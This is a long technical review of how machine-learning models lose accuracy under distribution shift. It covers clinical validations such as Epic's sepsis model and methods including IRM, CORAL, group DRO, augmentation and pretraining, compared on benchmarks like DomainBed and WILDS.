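Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second, which did better at every site. Epic's own tests of the second version had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so its accuracy held up well outside the company.

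However, each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it. The study included no test of the unadjusted model, so the result shows that local adjustment can work, but not that the model generalises to hospitals whose data it was not trained on. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method, so the improvement may not come from local data alone.

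The sites still differed considerably. To compare them, Wong and colleagues set each alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, among those scored | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
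| Alarm threshold (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The differences in AUC must come from the patients themselves or the way hospitals record them, not from how common sepsis is. Under pure label shift, the AUC would be the same everywhere, because it compares patients who have sepsis with patients who do not, regardless of how many there are of each. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay, and that Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated cases. Copying another hospital's threshold can also be dangerous. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

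These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases.

### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Psychiatrists want to predict which patients a drug will help. Chekroud (2018), in *Why Validation Matters*, noted that few researchers had checked whether models built on one sample of patients worked in another. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, still described such checks as rare.

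*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) found only a small loss of accuracy when models were tested on a different group of patients. Researchers built separate models from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in a first episode of psychosis to predict response to antipsychotic drugs after three months, then tested each group's models on the other group. For remission, balanced accuracy was 62.4% to 69% within a group and 63.5% to 65.7% across groups. Predictions of symptom severity worsened more. Their correlation with the true severity was 0.4 to 0.68 within a group and 0.4 to 0.5 across groups. However, the remission models had little accuracy to lose, since guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

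More training data may not help if many of the predictors are uninformative. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that models with 33 informative predictors generalised after training on 384 people, but models with many uninformative predictors added failed to generalise even with 1,414 people. Extra predictors often improve a model's score on the data it was fitted to, so a team with a small dataset could choose the worse model.

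The sepsis and psychosis results are encouraging, but they are too few to show that accuracy losses have shrunk generally. They also involve different tasks from the image tests of 2019 and 2020, so we can't measure progress by comparing the numbers.

### Accuracy on the line

In the ImageNet re-test, models that were more accurate on the old pictures were also more accurate on the new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

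The line's fit, measured by R² (the share of the variation in the models' results that the line accounts for), was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images of land use. For wildlife photos from new cameras, it was 0.88 among pretrained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved models along the line but not above it. Pretraining on other data produced a different line for the wildlife photos, but not for the satellite images.

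A strong correlation does not mean a small loss, because the whole line can lie well below equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified task in which two classes form round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ. It also pushes the centres in a random direction, but with thousands of dimensions this hardly affects any one classifier. For classifiers that separate the classes with a flat boundary, the result is approximately

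Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 80% falls to about 72%, so the more accurate model stays ahead.

The line predicts little about models whose original scores are nearly equal. This helps to reconcile it with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared copies of a network with almost identical standard test scores, while Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality.

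### Where the relation weakens or reverses

The formula assumes that the shift is unrelated to what individual models have learned. Shortcuts break this assumption because a shift that removes a shortcut harms only the models that rely on it. The relation can then become weak, as in the tumour data, where Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

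How closely the results fit a line also depends on the type of image damage. R² was 0.44 when the researchers added noise of equal strength in every direction to small photographs, and 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. This agrees with their theory, which predicts a line when the spread of the data grows by the same factor in all directions.

The models with the best original scores can even do worst on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and features irrelevant to the task. They observed it in coloured digits and in satellite images. In an invented example, a model has to tell two handwritten digits apart, but a quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong in both the original and the new pictures. The digit's colour matches the recorded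 label in 90% of the original pictures and in 10% of the new ones. A model that reads the shape perfectly agrees with 75% of the labels in both sets, while a model that uses only colour scores 90% and then 10%. If all the labels were correct, the shape model would score 100% on both sets, and using colour would give no advantage.

A model with higher average accuracy can also be less accurate for one group. Suppose that 90% of the people in a new population belong to one group and 10% to another. One model is right for 80% of the large group and 70% of the small one. A second model is right for 88% of the large group and 50% of the small one. The second model would look better on a plot of overall accuracy, at 84.2% against 79%, but it is 20 percentage points less accurate for the small group.

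### When the new place is a population

A new camera or stain changes how an image looks but not whether it shows a tumour, so a model trained on enough varied images could in principle be right everywhere. Moving to a new population can also bring concept shift, and Koh and colleagues note that many shifts in medicine are of this kind.

They found a similar problem in data on where proteins attach to DNA. The same DNA sequence can bind a protein in one type of cell but not in another, because proteins combine differently in different cells. They could not train a single model that worked for all the cell types, even with training data from each. They suspected that the inputs or the type of model were too limited. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this means λ was large for the models they tried.

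Models that use tables of facts about people, such as credit or medical records, seem especially likely to lose accuracy in new places, because each record leaves out so much. Suppose a model predicts from age, education and occupation whether someone earns more than $50,000. Of the people who share a certain age, education and occupation, 60% earn that much in one region and 40% in another, where wages are lower. The best prediction for them in the first region is "yes", which would be wrong for 60% of such people in the second. More data from the first region would not help, but adding local wages to the inputs might.

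*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, even though such data is used in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Miller and colleagues tested only image tasks, so the straight-line relationship they found between accuracy on familiar and new data is weak evidence that the model that scores best in one population will also score best in another.

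## How do the methods meant to prevent this work?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make models lose less accuracy on new populations. Each changes some part of ordinary training, such as the data, the features the model relies on or the quantity that training minimises. Each also needs an assumption about how the new population differs from the training data, because no method can work for every difference.

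### How surveys classify the methods

*Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods by the part of training they change. Unsupervised representation learning changes how a model describes its inputs before it receives any correct answers. Supervised model learning changes how the model learns to predict those answers. Optimisation methods replace the average loss with a worst-case loss and can be combined with almost any type of model. The survey divides supervised model learning methods by whether they need domain labels, which record the source of each example.

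Tamang and colleagues instead classify methods first by the kind of shift. For changes in the inputs, they then divide methods by what data developers have from the place of use, so domain generalisation is grouped with domain adaptation and transfer learning. Their other branch, for what they call concept or semantic shift, consists mostly of methods that reject or learn new categories. Most methods in that branch would not help if a hospital labelled the same X-ray differently. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey of domain generalisation, has a separate family for methods that alter the training data.

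| Method | Family in Liu and colleagues' survey | What it needs besides labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment | supervised model learning | domain labels |
| Invariant risk minimisation | supervised model learning | domain labels |
| Worst-group training | optimisation | group labels |
| Data augmentation | no family of its own | knowledge of changes that leave the answer the same |
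| Weight averaging | supervised model learning | nothing further |
| Pretraining | unsupervised representation learning | a large general dataset |

### Feature alignment

A model's features are the numbers it computes from an input before making its prediction. Feature alignment trains the model so that these numbers follow the same distribution in every domain. If images from two hospitals produce indistinguishable features, the prediction cannot depend on which hospital an image came from.

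Domain-adversarial training does this with three components:

1. A feature extractor F turns each input into features.
2. A label predictor C uses the features to predict the correct answer.
3. A domain classifier D uses the same features to predict which domain the input came from.

Training adjusts D to identify the domains as well as possible. It also adjusts F to help C and hinder D. The objective is

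minimum over F and C, maximum over D, of: label loss(F, C) − c · domain loss(F, D),

where c sets the importance of alignment. If even the best domain classifier can only guess, the features have the same distribution in every domain. Liu and colleagues trace the method to work on domain adaptation, where D separates training data from unlabelled data from the place of use. Later researchers adapted it to domain generalisation, where D can only separate the training domains from each other.

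CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no domain classifier. It computes the covariances of the features in each domain, which measure how the features vary together, and adds a penalty to the label loss:

label loss + c · ‖C₁ − C₂‖².

Here C₁ and C₂ are the tables of covariances for two domains, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Training with this penalty is easier than training two components against each other, but domains with equal covariances can still differ in other ways.

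Both methods suit covariate shifts that change only how the input looks, such as a different tissue stain. They can do harm when how common each label is also changes. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH were labelled as pneumonia. With perfectly aligned features, any model would flag the same share of X-rays at both hospitals. If it flagged 10%, it would miss pneumonia in at least 24.2% of all X-rays at Mount Sinai and raise false alarms on at least 8.8% at NIH. Whatever share it flagged, the two error rates would add up to at least 33 percentage points. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, alignment here reduces the divergence between the domains but increases λ, the combined error of the best single model for both.

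Developers can avoid this problem by aligning the features separately for each label, so that pneumonia cases at one hospital match pneumonia cases at the other. That requires labels from every domain. Even then, training aligns only the domains it includes, so images from another hospital with an unfamiliar scanner may not produce features in the same range.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Features can be distributed differently in two domains and still have the same relation to the correct answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method, IRM, meant to find such features. It requires a single prediction rule based on the features to be the best possible rule in every training domain.

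Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the idea with Coloured MNIST, a task like the earlier one with coloured digits and a quarter of the labels wrong. Here the model has to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and colour predicts the label more reliably in one of the two training domains than in the other.

| Cue used | Accuracy in training domain 1 | Accuracy in training domain 2 | Accuracy in test domain |
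|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour, which is right 85% of the time if the two training domains are equally large. Minimising the error in the worse training domain also favours colour, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in each domain and shape only 75%. A given shape implies a 75% chance of a certain label in both domains. A given colour implies an 80% chance in one and a 90% chance in the other, so no single rule based on colour is the best in both, and IRM therefore rules colour out.

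The exact requirement is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Let Φ(x) be the model's output and Rₑ its average loss in domain e. Training minimises

the sum over domains e of: Rₑ(Φ) + c · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)².

The number w multiplies the model's output, so in a classifier like this one, a larger w makes the predictions more confident. If w = 1 is the best choice in a domain, a tiny change in w does not affect the loss, so the slope of the loss is zero. A colour-based model with 85% confidence would be too confident in the first training domain and not confident enough in the second, so its slope would be non-zero in both. A shape-based model with 75% confidence would have a slope of zero in both.

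The penalty is difficult to tune. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings for the original experiment came from a random search over 50 trials, with c at about 91,000 after a warm-up period. A model that outputs zero for every input also has a slope of zero, so it incurs no penalty. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction attempt, reports that training got stuck at this solution, with 50% accuracy, when the penalty was too strong. Its successful runs exceeded 60% on the test domain, well above the 10% achieved by relying on colour but short of the ideal 75%.

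### What invariance costs

Invariance can make a model much less accurate in familiar domains. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a number y to predict, a cause x₁ and an effect x₂:

x₁ = random, with variance v

y = x₁ + noise with variance v

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The two training domains have v = 10 and v = 20. The invariant rule predicts y = x₁. With equal amounts of data from each domain, ordinary training gives y = x₁/16 + 15x₂/16, which puts most of the weight on x₂ because x₂ is so close to y. The mean squared errors follow from the equations.

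| Domain | Ordinary training | Invariant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training, v = 10 | 0.92 | 10 |
| Training, v = 20 | 0.96 | 20 |
| New, v = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| New, v = 10, but x₂ is always 0 | 18.8 | 10 |

In training, the invariant rule's error is more than ten times the ordinary rule's. The invariant rule does better than the ordinary one if the cause becomes more informative or the effect stops tracking y. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a rule by its worst error over every domain that could arise, including ones where x₂ takes enormous values. Only the invariant rule's worst error is finite. The ordinary rule is the better choice for a developer who expects x₂ to behave as it did in training.

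Feature alignment would fail in this example. The variance of x₁ differs between the training domains, so forcing each feature to have the same distribution across domains would rule out x₁, the one reliable cue.

### The case against IRM

IRM can reject a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability varies between training domains. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both domains, IRM could not have rejected it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset are useless as domains, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable may introduce new shortcuts. Their guarantee covers only linear models, not neural networks, and the number of domains it requires grows with the number of features. In their experiments, two or three domains were often enough.

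Rosenfeld and colleagues raised more serious objections in 2020. As Liu and colleagues summarise them, IRM's best solution for a classification task fails to recover the invariant rule more often than it succeeds, even in the linear case. A solution that uses only domain-specific features can satisfy IRM's requirement and have a lower loss than the best invariant rule. In the nonlinear case, IRM can fail badly unless the new data closely resemble the training data, and it is less needed when they do.

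Other criticism concerns the penalty used in practice in place of the exact requirement. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this version can miss the invariant feature in very simple problems and generalise worse than ordinary training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that the method's performance can fall sharply when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the answer.

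These results narrow the cases where IRM is worth trying. Liu and colleagues report a comparison in which IRM had no clear advantage under covariate shift, but came closer to the desired solution when a hidden common cause or an effect of the answer led ordinary training away from it. Coloured MNIST is such a case. The relation between the whole picture and its label changes, which makes it a concept shift, but the relation between shape and label does not. If no part of the input has a stable relation to the answer, as when hospitals define a disease differently, IRM has no stable relation to learn. A new population can also break a relation that held in every training domain. For example, people in another country may write 1s and 7s differently, which could not be predicted from the original countries' digits.

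### Learning from the order of the data

Domain labels are not always available, and some conditions change too gradually to divide into domains. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order in which developers collected the data. The method trains a model to produce features in which a detector of distribution shifts finds no sign of change during collection.

The detector processes the features in order. It measures how far each new example lies from its nearest neighbour among those so far, and ranks that distance against the distances for earlier examples. Without a shift, the ranks are spread evenly. The detector then computes the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that they are not. If the gambler starts with one unit and the data do not change, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. When the data do change, the winnings can grow quickly.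 Training minimises

average task loss + c · average winnings.

In a simulated task, a robot learned from demonstrations with three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colours, one after another. The features from ordinary training set off the detector, which means they still contained information about the colours. The features from Majumdar's method did not set it off, and the robot trained with that method could also handle colours very different from those in training.

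The method assumes that whatever will change once the model is in use already changed a little during data collection, while the useful features stayed stable. If a team photographed children first and adults later, hiding every change over time would remove information about age. Majumdar offers a version that looks for changes only among examples with the same correct answer, which avoids this problem but needs enough examples of each answer. Neither version can hide a difference that never occurred during collection. If a team photographed people from only one country, for example, the order of the photographs contains no information about how people elsewhere differ.

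### Training for the worst group

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and a developer must choose between two models.

| | Error on large group | Error on small group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 10% |

Ordinary training selects A because its average error is lower. If the small group's share of a new population is p, the average error is (2 + 38p)% for A and (5 + 5p)% for B. These are equal at p = 1/11, so B has the lower average error when the small group makes up more than about 9% of the population.

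Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model f for the lowest worst-case risk over a set U of possible populations:

minimum over f of the maximum over Q in U of R(f; Q).

In the version by Sagawa and colleagues (2019), U contains every possible mixture of the groups in the training data. A weighted average of the group losses can never exceed the largest of them, so the objective reduces to minimising the worst-group loss, and it selects model B. The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each batch of examples, it increases the weights of the groups with the highest losses, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

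A large neural network can fit every training example perfectly. All groups then have zero training loss, so reweighting the groups has no effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the objective with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The method also requires someone to define the groups and label each example. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that trains the model twice, giving more weight the second time to examples it got wrong the first time.

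The objective is designed for subpopulation shift. If the relation between inputs and answers within each group stays the same, model B will err on at most 10% of people in any mixture of the two groups. If developers treat each correct answer as a group, they get similar protection against label shift. But B might still err on 60% of people in a third group that was absent from training, and developers could not detect this by changing the weights on the two groups.

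Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, a solution to worst-case training over domains is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domains' losses. Worst-case training therefore protects against shifts to populations between the training domains but not beyond them. In their example with x₁ and x₂, it would rely on the effect x₂ even more than ordinary training does, giving it a weight of 20/21 instead of 15/16.

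Developers can make U larger than the set of mixtures, for example by including every population within a certain statistical distance of the training data. Some distance measures allow only different proportions of the existing examples, while others also allow small changes to the examples themselves. If U includes arbitrary changes to every input, worst-case training of a linear model gives the causal rule that IRM seeks. But Liu and colleagues warn that a set large enough to contain the real new population is often so large that the model makes only low-confidence predictions. They also cite a proof that, in classification, DRO can produce the model that is best for the original training population.

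### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps the correct answers unchanged. With T for a random alteration, such as a rotation or a change of colour, training minimises the average of

loss(f(T(x)), y)

over the examples and the alterations. It assumes that T does not change the correct answer or remove the information needed to find it.

When this holds, augmentation can be simple. If developers recolour the digits in Coloured MNIST at random, colour matches the label only half the time and is useless as a cue. A model that reads shapes perfectly would then score 75% in every domain, and a single training domain would be enough. However, the developers have to know in advance that colour is the shortcut. A suitable alteration is harder to find for the pneumonia X-rays, because most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital.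 Some alterations also destroy evidence. Randomly recolouring images of skin lesions, for example, could remove information needed for the diagnosis.

Mixup is a form of augmentation that needs less knowledge of the subject. It blends two examples and their answers in the same proportion:

new input = a · x₁ + (1 − a) · x₂

new answer = a · y₁ + (1 − a) · y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are any two training inputs. An even blend of a cat picture and a dog picture is therefore labelled "half cat, half dog". This is meant to make the model's output change smoothly between known examples. Tamang and colleagues caution that the method may do poorly when a shift is complex or structured.

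Augmentation can prepare a model for covariate shifts that a programmer can imitate, such as changes in blur, lighting or stain, but it cannot supply examples of a missing population. A model trained only on photographs of Norwegian adults, even with rotated and brightened copies added, still has no examples of how people age in a sunnier country.

### Weight averaging

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Weight averaging takes K snapshots of them during a single training run and uses the average:

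final weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K.

SWAD, a widely used version, monitors the error on held-out data to choose a stretch of training and takes a snapshot at every step in that stretch.

The theory behind weight averaging concerns the shape of the loss around the chosen weights. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss is ½ · h · (θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value and h measures the curvature. If θ starts at the best value and a new population moves that value by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in a steep valley (h = 100) but by only 0.005 in a flat one (h = 1). Late in a run, training tends to move back and forth across a valley, so an average of many snapshots of the weights often lies nearer the middle of a flat region than any single snapshot does.

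SWAD assumes that flatness is associated with generalisation, as Tamang and colleagues point out. The argument is most plausible for small covariate shifts, which move the valley slightly. Averaging requires no domain labels, but it adds no information about the new population. If every snapshot relies on the same shortcut, their average will too. A new population could also differ so much from the training data that a region that was flat in training is not flat for that population.

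### Pretraining and light fine-tuning

Pretraining gives a model features from a large general dataset before it learns the task of interest. Developers then fine-tune the model on their own, usually much smaller, dataset. In the lightest form they keep the pretrained features fixed and train only a new final layer. They can also adjust all the weights but limit how far they move, for example by minimising

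average loss + c · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights.

Heavier fine-tuning may fit the new dataset better but worsen results on other data. If all the fine-tuning images come from one hospital, training adapts the features to that hospital's images, and the final layer to the changed features. For images unlike any in the hospital's data, the features may have changed much less, so the final layer no longer suits those features. Keeping the features fixed avoids this mismatch, provided they were good enough for the task to begin with.

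The main assumption behind pretraining is that its data included inputs like those of the new population. A good benchmark score may then reflect earlier exposure to similar inputs, as it may for models trained on web-scale data. Liu and colleagues note that in two popular benchmarks, the domain of ordinary photographs resembles ImageNet, on which most image models are pretrained. Pretrained features can also retain differences between sources, just as the pathology networks encoded which hospital each image came from.

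Pretraining is most useful against covariate shift. Unlike the other methods, it can add information about a population that is missing from the labelled data. For instance, a model whose labelled chest X-rays all came from Edinburgh could learn what scans from Lagos look like by pretraining on a large unlabelled collection of them, but it could not learn from that collection which patients had pneumonia.

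## Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Most of these methods do about as well as ordinary training under equal conditions, and several do worse. Larger networks, pretraining and suitable data augmentation have often brought bigger gains than methods that make features or prediction rules consistent across domains. But comparisons can depend on how researchers choose each method's settings and on whether the test data were new to a pretrained model.

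### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, software that runs every method under the same conditions, and used it to compare ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets.

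For each dataset, the researchers held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the others. For each test domain, they tried every method with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the size of each training step or the weight of a penalty. They trained on 80% of the images from each domain and used the other 20% to choose among the 20 resulting models. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total. On the five datasets that don't consist of digits, every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

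The table gives the average accuracy (%) on held-out domains for four of the methods. Group DRO is the worst-group training method of Sagawa and colleagues, applied here with each domain treated as a group.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | link between colour and label | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
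| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | photo collection | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| PACS | style, such as photo or sketch | 85.5 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| OfficeHome | style, such as clip art or product photo | 66.5 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| TerraIncognita | location of wildlife camera | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | style | 40.9 | 41.5 | 33.9 | 33.3 |
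| Average | | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 64.8 |

CORAL had the highest average of all 14 methods, but no method beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin. The study used only three repetitions, so it could have missed a small gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise developers to use ordinary training or CORAL.

Some of the gains in earlier papers may have come from weak baselines. Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered ordinary training's accuracy by about five points on the five datasets without digits, while CORAL's lead on those datasets was 1.3 points. The published accuracy of a method called RSC was 87.8% on PACS, but in DomainBed it reached 85.2%, slightly below ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that a better implementation of a competing method might still beat ordinary training.

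Many of the methods behave like ordinary training when their penalty's weight is close to zero, so a similar score does not show that the penalty helped. IRM trails ordinary training by 1.2 points on average, but by a quarter of a point when the DomainNet dataset is excluded.

### How the choice of settings decides the result

Developers usually train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data, examples held out of training. In domain generalisation, it matters which domain the validation data come from.

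In Coloured MNIST, for example, a model that relies on colour beats one that relies on shape in the training domains but does far worse in the test domain. If developers choose between the models using data from the training domains, they will discard the one that relies on shape, which is the one IRM is meant to find.

DomainBed compared three ways of choosing a model. Training-domain validation, used for the results above, tests models on held-out examples from all the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains trial models without one training domain and tests them on that domain. Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the domain that the experiment is supposed to treat as unknown.

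| Validation data | Ordinary training, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| One training domain left out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test domain | 68.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

IRM's lead on Coloured MNIST grows from half a point with training-domain validation to almost ten points with test-domain validation. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most of the methods beat ordinary training on artificial tasks like this one. The table suggests that such a win can depend on using test-domain labels for validation.

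Test-domain validation uses labelled data from the test domain, which the experiment is meant to do without. A firm that supplies a model to an unfamiliar hospital has no labelled images from that hospital, and if it had some, it could train on them. Access to such data can also improve accuracy more than the choice of method does. On TerraIncognita, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 46.1% to 53.0%, even though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one check per combination of settings.

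Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real problem more fairly, but it assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another. It also leaves less data for the trial models. Coloured MNIST has only two training domains at a time, so each trial model trains on a single one, and IRM has no second domain to compare it with. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation, which contradicts their statement that no method beat it by more than one point under any of the three approaches. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings, because they consider a method incomplete without such a rule.

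### Why another large comparison found progress

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and concluded that some clearly improve on ordinary training. They used six image datasets: four simple synthetic ones, the tumour images from WILDS and its wildlife photos. In each dataset, they chose one attribute as the answer and another, such as colour or hospital, as a nuisance, and created three kinds of shift:

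- a shortcut, where the nuisance predicts the answer in training but not in the test
- scarce data, where some values of the nuisance are rare in training
- unseen data, where some values are missing from training altogether.

Pretraining on ImageNet gave the best results with scarce data and was among the best methods with unseen data. Learned augmentation worked best against shortcuts. It uses a second network to redraw each training image with a different value of the nuisance, such as another hospital's staining. Methods meant to make features independent of the domain, including IRM, CORAL and domain-adversarial training, were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

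The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. DomainBed's version of ordinary training already included ImageNet pretraining and augmentation on every dataset except those of digits, whereas Wiles and colleagues counted these as separate methods and measured their gains over a plainer baseline. Both studies found little benefit from the specialised domain generalisation methods.

No method was best in every case. Pretraining did best on the synthetic datasets, but augmentation or domain-adversarial training did better on the tumour images. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on the tumour images, probably because colour carries information about the tissue. The result could also change when the attribute the model had to predict was swapped with the one it had to ignore. The methods differed at recognising shapes in unseen colours, but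 all of them generalised perfectly when recognising the colours of unseen shapes. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

### WILDS and clinical data

Artificial shifts may not represent those models meet in use. On the real shifts in WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that CORAL, IRM and Group DRO generally failed to improve on ordinary training and sometimes did worse. The exception was the data on toxic comments, where the aim was to do well on the worst demographic group. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) reported in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that CORAL and IRM each scored more than ten points below ordinary training on an early version of the tumour benchmark. Accuracy on that dataset varies a lot with the random seed, so the exact size of the deficit is uncertain.

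Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven other methods on four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained on two American collections with about 441,000 images in total, and tested on PadChest, the only collection from outside the United States. The two tasks were to detect eight findings at once and to detect only pneumonia. The table gives each method's AUC on PadChest, with settings chosen on the training domains.

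| Method | Eight findings | Pneumonia only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on PadChest itself | 0.894 | 0.841 |
| Ordinary training | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| Four other methods | 0.794 to 0.847 | 0.600 to 0.727 |

For the eight findings, no method recovered any of the performance lost in moving to a new hospital. CORAL recovered about a third of the loss for pneumonia, but this may be due to chance, because its lead over ordinary training was smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training's score over five repetitions (0.053).

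The same researchers also tried to predict deaths in intensive care, using records from 30,680 patients. A model trained in the ordinary way on other American regions reached an AUC of 0.879 in the South, while one trained on the South's own data reached only 0.852. Moving to a new region had caused no loss of accuracy, so this test could not show whether the methods prevent one. Predictions got worse as the researchers increased the weight of the penalties, which shows that the methods can do harm.

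They then planted a shortcut in the intensive-care data, an extra input that matched the true outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the test region. With settings chosen on the training regions, ordinary training scored 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best alternative scored 0.400. Ordinary training without the extra input scored about 0.87. When the researchers instead chose settings on a separate group of hospitals where the input was right half the time, ordinary training scored 0.678 and the best alternative, IRM, scored 0.733. Better validation data therefore added 0.37 to ordinary training's score, while changing the method added less than 0.1 in either case. The researchers had designed this validation group to fall between the training and test regions, and developers can't count on having one like it.

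In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed some patients so that the link between sex and the outcome differed between the training and test data. No method improved on ordinary training in both overall performance and equality between men and women. The few that substantially reduced the gap between men and women performed much worse overall.

Patients and their treatment also change over time within a hospital. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, compared methods across years of clinical data instead of across hospitals. According to *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, they found that conventional models lose much of their performance as the data change. This finding doesn't show that specialised training solves the problem. Pretraining may be more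 promising here too. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* studied models pretrained on large numbers of unlabelled health records and, as its title states, found them more robust to changes over time.

### The case for the specialised methods

Defenders of these methods can reply that an average over many datasets is the wrong test, because each method was built for a particular kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in the first version of their paper that Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets where the domain affects the relation between image and label. IRM was designed for such cases, so the other six datasets barely test its intended use. The toxic comments task in WILDS also supports this reply, since it was the exception there and it involved unequal groups, the problem that Group DRO addresses.

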